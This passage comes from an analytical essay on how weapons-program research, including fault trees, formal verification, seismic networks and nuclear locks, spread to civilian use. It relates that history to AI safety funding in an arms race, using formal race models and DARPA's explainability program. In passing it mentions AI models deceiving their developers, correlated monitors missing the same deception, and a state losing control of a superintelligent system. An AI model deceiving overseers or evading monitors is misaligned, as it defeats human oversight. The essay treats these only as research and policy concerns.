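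They found that military spending has large and lasting effects on output because it shifts public spending toward research. Innovation and private investment rise in the medium term, followed by productivity and GDP. Public research has lasting effects even without a war, while the effects of public investment fade sooner. In their 2022 draft, they found that military spending reduced private investment for the first four years before raising it. According to Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK*, the long-run multiplier reaches 1.2 to 2 when the money goes to research.

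Antolin-Diaz and Surico measured something different from Fieldhouse and Mertens, who couldn't tell whether defense research raised productivity at all. A military buildup often brings more civilian research too, and Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute their result to public research of every kind. Their data also include both world wars, which produced the largest swings in US military spending, while Fieldhouse and Mertens's data start in 1947. Antolin-Diaz and Surico's result therefore probably partly reflects the years when OSRD was operating, so it isn't fully independent of what Gross and Sampat found.

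Part of the rise in investment may have nothing to do with research. Carl, Coyle and Mereb (2026) found that news of higher military spending raises investment by listed US companies over five years, and that defense contractors don't drive the increase. They point to lower long-term interest rates. Lower rates would help explain the investment, but they are a less natural explanation for productivity that rises many years later.

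### Soviet science cities

The Soviet government also concentrated strategic research in chosen places, which economists call science cities. Gross and Sampat report that a 2022 study by Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia found that people in these cities are now better educated, earn more and produce more patents than people in otherwise similar places. These local advantages persisted even though the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and later collapsed.

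These cities' prosperity may not show that even secretive states produce spillovers, because local prosperity is a poor measure of how far knowledge traveled. The state moved educated people there, and some of the present advantage may exist because they and their children stayed. Some of the cities were also closed to outsiders. If places can gain this much under such rules, the growth of American research clusters after 1945 isn't by itself proof of openness. The stronger American evidence is that firms from outside the war program joined in.

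### Why the programs may have differed

The table compares OSRD with NASA's contracts. The OSRD entries come from Gross and Sampat's 2022 revision. The NASA entries come from Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft, except the one in the last row, which comes from the published version.

| | OSRD, 1940–1945 | NASA contracts in the space race |
|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | Many projects barely conceived or stuck before the war | Mostly combined or sped up existing technologies |
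| Range of uses | Electronics, communications, medicine and others | Mostly transportation equipment and electronics |
| Share of money going to the top ten | 60% | Nearly 70% (1965) |
| Main recipients | Universities and firms; MIT, Harvard and Caltech received nearly half | Large manufacturers |
| Results made public | 2,637 patents and 2,463 scientific publications | Patents, rising from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969 |
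| Gains beyond the recipients | New and incoming firms, nearby technologies | None detected locally |

OSRD had 461 contractors but concentrated its money almost as heavily as NASA did, so the number of contractors explains less than one might expect. The two agencies differed more in the kind of recipient they funded. OSRD's largest laboratories were at universities, which drew scientists from around the country, and many of those scientists went elsewhere when the war ended. NASA's largest contractors were companies such as Boeing and North American Aviation, which had good reason to keep their best engineers.

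Openness doesn't explain the difference in spillovers very well either. OSRD did much of its work in secret during the war, whereas NASA was a civilian agency, and the law gave the government rights to NASA contractors' inventions unless the agency waived them. If publication were enough to produce large local spillovers, NASA should have produced them. Outsiders also need a use for what they read, and few manufacturers could use equipment designed for landing on the Moon.

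The maturity of the technology and its breadth of use seem like the best remaining explanations. Kantor said in the interview that the Moon program "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development. OSRD pushed several technologies well past what anyone had been able to build, and its gains were largest in electrical and electronic technology, which many industries could use. Both programs did mainly applied research, so the difference can't just be that only basic research spreads.

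Timing may matter too. OSRD brought public money into fields that had received hardly any. By the time NASA was founded, the military had been funding aircraft, missiles and electronics for over a decade, so the most useful discoveries may already have been under way. Two programs are too few to tell these explanations apart. The studies also measured different outcomes, mainly patents in one case and factory output in the other, so the programs' real effects may have been more similar than the results suggest.

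### What lists of spin-offs can prove

Arguments for government research often rely on lists of famous products, usually the internet, GPS and semiconductors. London Business School's *Defence spending fuels innovation but not how you think* mentions satellite technology and the EpiPen. These examples show that military research can produce things of great civilian value, but they can't be used to estimate the average return because they were chosen for their success. Such lists omit failures like OSRD's work on synthetic penicillin, which failed despite early enthusiasm.

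In a hypothetical example, two governments' research programs each produced the same three famous spin-offs, worth a total of $30 billion to civilians. The first government spent $10 billion on research and the second spent $100 billion, and none of their other research benefited civilians. The first got $3 of civilian benefit per dollar spent and the second got 30 cents, even though their lists of spin-offs are identical.

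A list also tends to include a product's entire value, even if the program only made it available sooner. If a technology is worth $10 billion a year and the program brought it forward by five years, the program added about $50 billion, but counting 50 years of use would give $500 billion. The right figure is especially hard to find for semiconductors because several organizations contributed to them. OSRD funded early work, AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and NASA helped speed up the development of integrated circuits. If each put the modern chip on its own list, adding the lists together would count it several times.

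GPS has a similar problem, since a spin-off often needs a civilian market that the original program didn't create. Gaetani and Whalley (2026) found in *Old Space, New Space* that the largest surge in space patenting came in the 1990s, around two decades after the last Moon landing. It coincided with new rules on radio spectrum and licensing and with demand from the internet, telecommunications and GPS. They stress that their evidence is descriptive, so it can't establish that the rules caused the surge. But the original military or space spending is harder to credit with the whole result given this evidence.

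It would also be a mistake to dismiss the lists altogether, because returns to research are very uneven. A few successes could cover the cost of everything else without showing up in a comparison of counties. In AI safety, one method that reliably detected deception in models might be worth more than hundreds of ordinary results, so a typical return would be a poor guide to the total. But a government can't use the lists to estimate how likely such a success is.

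### Where alignment and interpretability fit

Alignment and interpretability research most resembles OSRD's work in being immature. Researchers don't yet have dependable methods for the systems that worry them most, so a large effort could plausibly produce something new instead of combining what exists. A good way of reading a model's internal activity might also work on many companies' models, much as advances in electronics served many industries. Published methods are very easy to copy, so they could spread faster than radar engineering did.

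Not all safety research has these features. Making one military model follow its operators' instructions would be closer to NASA's work, because much of the result would be specific to that system. NASA demanded unusually high reliability from its contractors, and at one of its centers they had to give up "mass production with acceptable errors" and aim for no errors. Kantor and Whalley found no rise in productivity in the industries that did the work. But their measure wouldn't detect a fall in accidents, so it is weak evidence on whether the habits spread.

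Safety research also lacks some conditions that seem to have helped wartime research spread to civilian industry after 1945. Thousands of firms could build electronic equipment, but only a few organizations can train frontier models or study their internals freely. A method for preventing rare failures may have no paying customer, unlike the products sold by the firms that gathered around wartime research. Universities were central to the wartime effort, while companies now own the most capable models.

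The gains from OSRD research went to counties that were already inventive, and US patenting grew faster than patenting in Britain and France, even though both were allies. If safety research followed the same pattern, existing AI centers would benefit most. That would be a problem because a safety spillover is most valuable when it reaches every developer who could cause an accident.

OSRD also lasted only as long as the war, and many of its scientists then returned to civilian work, taking what they had learned with them. An AI race has no obvious end, and a government that expects it to continue has much less reason to release its researchers to civilian industry.

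## How safety methods from weapons programs reached civilian use

Weapons programs have also paid for ways to prevent accidents and check that machines do what they should. These are closer precedents for AI safety research than radar or rockets. Several spread widely, usually because engineers could publish the method and civilian companies, regulators or scientists had their own reasons to want it. Openness wasn't enough without that demand. The US military spent years trying to get companies to sell computers with mathematically proven security, but hardly anyone bought them.

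### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis is a way to find out how a system could fail. An engineer starts with one disaster, such as an unintended missile launch, and works backward through the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed the technique for the US Air Force in about 1961, according to a history by Ericson (1999). The Air Force wanted to evaluate the launch control system of its new Minuteman nuclear missile.

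The engineer draws the failures as a tree and joins them with two main kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, with a 1% and a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If either pump can cool the reactor alone, it loses cooling only when both fail. This is an AND gate, and if the failures are independent, the probability is:

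*0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or about once in 5,000 years*

If the reactor needs both pumps, either failure is enough. This is an OR gate. Adding the probabilities would count the years in which both pumps fail twice, so the engineer subtracts that overlap:

*0.01 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0298, or about once in 34 years*

A design that can run on one pump is therefore about 150 times less likely to lose cooling. But this figure depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. If they share a power supply that has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, that design's risk rises about sixfold, from 0.02% to 0.12%. Similarly, two AI monitors trained on similar data may well miss the same deception, so multiplying their failure rates would make a system look much safer than it is.

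Fault tree analysis spread partly because one company built both missiles and airliners. According to Ericson, David Haasl of Boeing saw the method's value in 1963, and Boeing began applying it to the whole Minuteman system the next year. In a later document on aircraft design, Boeing reported that its engineers had adapted fault trees for the Supersonic Transport, a planned airliner, and for other commercial aircraft. Boeing also credited the method when the Air Force rated Minuteman its safest long-range missile. Boeing had an interest in making that claim, but its use of the method on its civilian products is better evidence that engineers found it useful.

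Engineers outside Boeing could learn about fault trees from a 1965 safety symposium in Seattle, held by Boeing and the University of Washington, which included some of the first public papers on the method. The nuclear power industry took up the method on a large scale after the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team used fault trees to estimate how often safety equipment would fail, and combined them with event trees, which work forward from an initial fault to its possible consequences. Because the study was public, outsiders could examine it. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

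The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors, then published a textbook on the method, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), and sold it to the public for $5.50. Haasl, who had left Boeing, was one of its four authors, and another worked at the University of Washington. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, which dates the invention to 1962, the technique also spread to chemical and pharmaceutical engineering.

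The Air Force gave up very little by letting the method spread to civilian use. A reader of the handbook could analyze a chemical plant without learning anything about Minuteman, and the weak points Boeing had found in the missile could stay secret.

### Mathematical proof and computer security

Computer security is a closer parallel to AI alignment, because the military was trying to find out how complicated software would behave in untested situations. In the 1960s, time-sharing computers let several people use one machine at once. The armed services needed to keep a user with a "secret" clearance from reading "top secret" files on the same machine. In 1972, an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of a safe way to keep users apart was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. Experts had succeeded whenever they tried to break into existing systems.

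*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the solution that the military then paid for. A small program called a security kernel would check every request for data, so only the kernel, not the whole operating system, had to be trustworthy. Mathematicians would define security exactly and prove that the kernel could never violate the definition. Proving that a program or its design meets an exact specification is called formal verification.

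David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the standard definition of security for computers holding classified data at the Mitre Corporation, with Air Force money. Its two main rules were that nobody could read data above their clearance and that no program with access to secret data could write to a less secret file. The second rule was meant to stop a malicious program hidden inside a useful one from copying secrets to a place where anyone could read them.

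During the 1970s, US agencies paid SRI International, a research institute in California, and several universities to build software that helped people write the proofs. Academics needed to publish, and much of the work was open, although researchers funded by the National Security Agency (NSA) could not name it as their sponsor. Progress was slow. SRI began its Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and suggested in its report seven years later that "potentially secure" might be a better name. On one of the few completed projects, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one person would need roughly 7 to 20 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work.

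#### The Orange Book

In 1983, the Defense Department published criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems, which people called the Orange Book after its cover. The grades ran from D, for little or no protection, up to A1. Even A1 required a proof only of the system's design, so the code could still contain mistakes that the proof would not reveal.

The Defense Department hoped that companies would build secure systems at their own expense and sell them to everyone. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official behind the plan, wanted an open center that would persuade companies to take part. The NSA had traditionally given contractors exact instructions and classified the results. When Walker proposed putting the center in the Commerce Department, the NSA's director pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president. They settled on a separate center inside the NSA, but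 by 1990 the agency had merged most of the center's work with its older, more secretive side.

That arrangement seems to have slowed the spread of the proof tools. Once the center endorsed a tool, export controls applied to it. Its developers also had to convert it to run on Multics, the center's own computer system, while other users were moving to separate machines. Walker complained that the NSA had "submerged" the technology without advancing it. He was not neutral, since he had fought the agency over this issue, but the restrictions are documented.

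Few companies reached the top grade, A1. The annual counts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Only four were at A1, while 60 were at two of the lower grades, C2 and B1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the first A1 system. Digital Equipment spent most of the 1980s working on another A1 system and then canceled it.

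Lipner made that decision himself, and he told MacKenzie and Pottinger that export controls would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. But he had other reasons too. By the time the system was ready, most customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Government agencies were unreliable buyers because they often asked for high security and then waived the requirement. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open at most 5% more of the market than the grade below it.

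The military had also defined security in a way that suited few other buyers. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them, and they had no system of clearances to enforce. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that the emphasis on preventing disclosure seemed excessive to many commercial users. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* adds that the grades were explicitly for standalone computers, which were becoming less common as networks grew. Products from a fully open program with the same aims would probably have sold poorly too, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the weak sales.

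The more modest features did become normal. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at C2, which requires controls on who may open a file and a log of what users do. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway. He also notes that evaluated products fared no better than others when independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s. A government certificate for AI models could have the same weakness if it rewards good documentation more than good behavior.

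#### How proof found civilian customers

The proof tools found a better market in chip design after an expensive flaw in Intel's Pentium processor. In 1994, users discovered that the chip gave wrong answers to certain divisions, and the recall cost about $475 million, according to Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*. Intel's rival AMD then worked with J Strother Moore and his colleagues to prove that the division program in its own new chip was correct. They used a descendant of the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, the main tool in SRI's early security work. This use came about 20 years after the first security grants and had nothing to do with keeping military secrets. Companies have since applied related methods more widely. Amazon, for example, uses them in cloud security, according to Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

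Formal verification is harder to apply to alignment, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do. Bell and LaPadula wrote one for file access, but even their rules needed exceptions for ordinary jobs such as printing. Nobody has written an exact statement of what it means for an AI model to do what its users intend. AI that writes proofs would remove much of the labor cost that held the field back in the 1980s, but it wouldn't provide that statement.

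### The seismic network

Vela Uniform was a Pentagon research program for detecting underground nuclear tests. It began in 1959, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on testing. Underground explosions produce waves much like those of small earthquakes, and American scientists had become less confident that anyone could tell the two apart. A government panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended much more earthquake research and better instruments around the world.

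One way to tell an explosion from an earthquake is to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so all stations should first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. The first movement is hard to read when the signal is small, so seismologists also compare the strength of waves that travel along the surface with that of waves that pass through the Earth. Both tests need comparable readings from many stations, but in the 1950s observatories used many different instruments.

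During the 1960s, the Pentagon paid for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, to give matching seismometers and accurate clocks to about 120 stations in some 60 countries, many at universities. The agency copied the recordings onto film and sold them cheaply to any researcher who asked. University scientists funded by Vela Uniform could also publish their work.

Civilian research benefited quickly. In 1967, Lynn Sykes of Columbia University used recordings from the network to study earthquakes along mid-ocean ridges. From the pattern of pushes and pulls, he worked out which way the seafloor was sliding, which matched the prediction of the new theory of plate tectonics. The Pentagon wanted the same kind of measurement to detect bomb tests. The network's records soon became some of the strongest evidence that the continents and ocean floors move.

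Keeping the network open helped its funder because foreign universities were more likely to host a scientific station than an American intelligence post, and because the data could help persuade other countries only if they could check it. But the Air Force also ran a separate, classified network for monitoring Soviet tests. The open network didn't settle the diplomatic dispute over how to verify a full test ban. Soviet negotiators maintained that countries could do this with their own instruments, while the United States wanted inspections as well. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

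Vela Uniform was meant to monitor a rival rather than prevent accidents, so it is a looser precedent for alignment research. It is more relevant to how states might verify an agreement about AI, since each side would want evidence the other could not dismiss as invented.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents unauthorized detonation. By the early 1960s, the United States had placed many nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe and had weak control over some of them. American inspectors in Germany found an armed plane with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, where the only visible American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, show that officials feared both an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic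 attempt to fire one".

President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install locks on them. In June 1962, his *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962) committed the government to buying locks for all weapons in NATO commands. The money came through the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons. The following March, the locks became a program of the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

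The first locks were simple combination locks. In later versions, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock disabled the weapon. How the locks resist tampering remains largely secret, because a thief could use that knowledge. Kennedy's order may also have had a civilian by-product. Bellovin (2004) reports a retired NSA cryptographer's claim that it led the agency to discover public-key cryptography in secret.

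#### What the Soviet Union learned

The public evidence suggests that the United States made the idea of PALs known to the Soviet Union but kept the designs secret. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes "cooperation with the Soviet Union" on PALs, which could suggest that American engineers also handed over the technology, but the public evidence for that is weaker. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, told an arms control symposium in Michigan about American efforts to put electromechanical locks on nuclear weapons. Officials hoped that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. A Soviet reader could learn from such a speech that locks were practical, but not how to build a good one.

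The motive was self-protection, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The United States also had little to lose, since a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But locks made weapons easier to use as well as safer. The American military came to accept them partly because it could then spread its weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them.

It is unclear whether the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had just alarmed Soviet leaders. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, found that the Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba in October 1962 had no technical locks. Fidel Castro urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike if American forces invaded. The local Soviet commander asked for authority to prepare his short-range nuclear missiles, and Moscow refused. Kramer argues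 that the crisis taught Soviet leaders to add technical safeguards to their strict procedures.

McNaughton spoke less than two months after the crisis, so the timing fits either explanation. Kramer also cautions that the most important documents are in Moscow, where historians could not see them. The American disclosure may have sped up Soviet work on locks or made that work easier to defend inside the Soviet government, but nobody has shown that the disclosure caused it.

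In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, as it saw fit. This did not require either country to share its designs.

The United States set a similar limit with China. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. But in the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly decided not to share PAL technology with China, because doing so might have revealed too much about American weapons.

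RAND sees the same difficulty in AI, where helping China make its models safer might also make them more capable. RAND suggests that the United States may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. This worry seems stronger for AI than it was for nuclear locks, because alignment methods make a model more likely to do what its owner wants, which is much of what makes it useful. A method for detecting that a model is deceiving its developers probably carries less of this risk, though a developer could still use it to build a better model.

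### Accident records that stayed secret

RAND's suggestion of incident reporting has an awkward precedent, because the United States kept much of its nuclear accident record secret. In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The public knew about the crash, but not how close one bomb had come to exploding. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons' non-nuclear parts, concluded in a memo that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. The memo became public only in 2013.

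Official counts also left out many accidents and incidents. The Pentagon's public list has 32 serious accidents from 1950 to 1980. A document that the journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained recorded at least 700 significant accidents and incidents, involving 1,250 weapons, from 1950 to 1968 alone. Most of these were far less serious than Goldsboro, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. But minor incidents are often the best evidence of how a major accident could happen, and outsiders could not study them.

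Safety studies stayed inside the government too. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a 1958 study of accidental and unauthorized detonation by Fred Iklé of RAND, completed more than two years before the Goldsboro crash. Iklé's work influenced officials and helped build support for locks. Safety research was therefore still useful to the government that paid for it, but secrecy kept independent engineers from checking whether the military had acted on the findings, at a time when the Joint Chiefs of Staff were arguing that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their purpose.

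In 1990, a panel of scientists led by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed weapon safety for Congress. Newer three-dimensional computer models had shown that the risk of an accidental detonation was greater than weapon designers had believed, and the panel called for improvements. Its members had security clearances but did not run the weapons program. Their work suggests that outside reviews are worth having and can find problems without everything being public, although this one came decades after the first accidents.

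Keeping records secret also limits how useful a published method can be. Anyone can draw a fault tree, but the result depends on failure rates, which come from records of past failures. In an AI race, a government might likewise publish a technique for monitoring models but classify the cases in which monitors had failed. Outsiders would then have the technique but little idea of how far to trust it.

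### Why some methods spread

The methods that spread furthest were useful without any knowledge of the weapon behind them. Reactor engineers and geologists could use them without knowing how Minuteman worked or how to build a bomb. Where a method protected against enemies as well as accidents, as with the locks, the general idea could spread while the details stayed secret. Within a single weapon, too, protections against accidents can be easier to disclose than protections against enemies. Designers have written openly about "unique signals", special electrical patterns that prevent stray current from arming a bomb, because publishing the details doesn't make an accident more likely. For the same reason, AI safety research should be easier to release than AI security research, but only if officials treat the two separately.

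The methods that spread were also in strong demand outside the military. Reactor regulators needed estimates of accident risk, chipmakers wanted to avoid another recall, and seismologists had long wanted comparable data. There was no such demand for the Orange Book's highest grades. Methods of catching rare AI failures may also lack demand until an accident costs a company a lot of money, but a regulator could create it earlier, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for fault trees.

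In several cases, people who knew a method from weapons work brought it to civilian use themselves. Haasl went from Boeing's missile work to writing a civilian handbook, and Moore's theorem prover went from military software to commercial chips. This fits Gross and Sampat's finding that much of the benefit of wartime research seems to have spread by means other than documents. It also implies that keeping safety researchers inside a secret program for their whole careers would prevent some of this spread, even if the program published some papers.

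These few cases, like the lists of famous spin-offs, are biased toward successes because historians remember those, so they can't show how often defense-funded safety methods spread. Reactor engineers might have invented something like a fault tree within a few years without the military, since they faced the same problem.

Safety methods from weapons programs may differ from AI safety methods most in how general they are. Fault tree analysis works on nearly any machine, but many interpretability results concern one model. Suppose a state laboratory found which patterns of internal activity accompany deception in its own classified model. If the laboratory published its procedure for finding these patterns, outsiders could learn from it, but the patterns themselves might not accompany deception in another model.

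## What a state in an AI race would spend on safety research

A state in an AI race would probably pay well for work that makes its own AI systems dependable, and much less for safety work that mainly benefits other people or systems that nobody has built yet. The balance between the two affects the share of total effort spent on safety, which is the second factor in usable safety research. Theoretical models of races mostly predict too little caution, but they assume that safety work slows a developer down, which isn't true of all the safety work that armed forces buy.

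### A model in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

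Three other numbers describe the race:

- ***n*** is the number of teams.
- ***μ*** (mu) is the highest possible capability. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- ***e*** is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

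Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 with an enmity of 0.8. The laggard can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than 0.2. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which the laggard has no reason to try:

*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25*

To overtake the leader, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, for an average payoff of just under 0.05. Letting the leader win is worth slightly more (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05), so the laggard stays back. The leader still has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. That chance would fall to 25% with a lead of 0.6 and to zero with a lead of 0.8 or more.

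Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall risk. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 37.5% | 58.3% |
| Only its own capability | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| Everyone's capability | 58.7% | 68.8% |

Merging companies into one national project would reduce the number of teams, which lowers the risk in every case here, but it could also raise enmity, since states may mind losing to each other more than companies do. If teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', three companies with an enmity of 0.4 would run a 17% risk, less than half the risk of two states with an enmity of 0.8.

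Information also makes disaster more likely in these examples, because a team that knows its rival is close has a definite reason to cut safety. Still, hiding progress isn't always better for states. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

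This model covers precautions but not research, so teams in it cannot find or share less burdensome ways to be safe. It is therefore a better guide to how careful a racing state would be than to how much that state would spend on safety research. A state that finds precautions burdensome might even spend more on research that makes them less so.

### What more safety research can do in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that includes safety research, though the racers are companies and not states. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger at every later stage.

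In the main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not estimates of the real risk. The risk would fall to 53.6% if every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, and to 4.1% if the companies instead agreed on a slower pace.

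Safety spending does so little partly because Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has steeply diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, five times as much computing power for safety makes learning only about 60% faster. A more optimistic assumption would make safety spending look better, but the result is still a reason not to treat a bigger safety budget as a substitute for time.

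The same point applies to the accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, in which they accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan argues that audits can lower risk but won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

### Who cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

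Research on such races has found that a narrowing gap can either raise or lower the risk. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back, and the danger grows as it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning, so catching up makes the race safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some behavioral support for the idea that laggards cut corners. Participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, although they were playing a game and answered to far fewer people than a government does.

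Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase total risk. As an invented example, suppose two states use a version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster and avoid a more powerful version with a 30% risk. If research halves the risk of the powerful version to 15% and both states switch to it, the overall risk triples. If the states were hostile enough to be using the powerful version already, the same research would halve the overall risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety advances are more likely to reduce total risk when hostility is high. This is a reason to release safety results even to a hostile rival, provided the results don't also make its systems more powerful.

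### The Manhattan trap

Some American officials and writers want a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind such proposals: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed. It argues that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

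A rival that held these beliefs would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, or steal from it. A system that could defeat every other military would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even if the owner kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think could end liberal democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

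| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that holds back gets** | 10 | 0 |
| **A state that races gets** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will do the same. But the threshold depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were worth 9.5 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers a Chinese system just as bad as losing control.

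*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that if the winner takes everything and a disaster would ruin everyone, states will race however large the catastrophe would be. Waiting does not protect a state, because it would suffer from its rival's mistakes anyway. The disagreement is mostly about whether both states can hold back together. Joint restraint would avoid the disaster, but one state's restraint does little good if the other will build the system regardless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for restraint.

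Katzke and Futerman's claim about research budgets has weaker support. They say a race gives states a reason to move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable. They cite Armstrong and colleagues' model and a series of war games, neither of which measured what governments spend.

#### Two replies

One reply is that a government should get well ahead and then use some of its lead for safety, since the formula for the leader's safety implies that a state with a secure lead can be more cautious. But a lead is hard to keep. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Test scores are a poor measure of how many months one country is ahead, but a leader that sees the gap closing this fast would not feel secure. It may also never decide that its lead is large enough to give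 any of it up.

The other reply is that armed forces need systems that obey. A drone that misreads its orders is a bad weapon. This kind of safety improves performance, so a race could increase spending on it. The reply is fairly convincing for failures that a military would notice in training or combat, but less so for failures that occur only in situations nobody has tried.

### What DARPA bought

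The best-documented example of a defense agency funding something like interpretability is Explainable AI (XAI), a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran from 2017 to 2021. The program was meant to help people who rely on an AI system know when to trust it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) gives the example of an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity but often raises false alarms. To decide which alerts to pursue, the analyst needs to know why the software flagged them.

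Eleven teams developed explanation methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed how neural networks learn, so that the networks would use features people could recognize. Others built models with a simpler structure, or fitted a simpler model to the outputs of a finished one. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. In the planned experiments, people would do a task with full, partial and no explanations, and with an ordinary AI system for comparison.

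*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the program's manager, Turek, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for safety.

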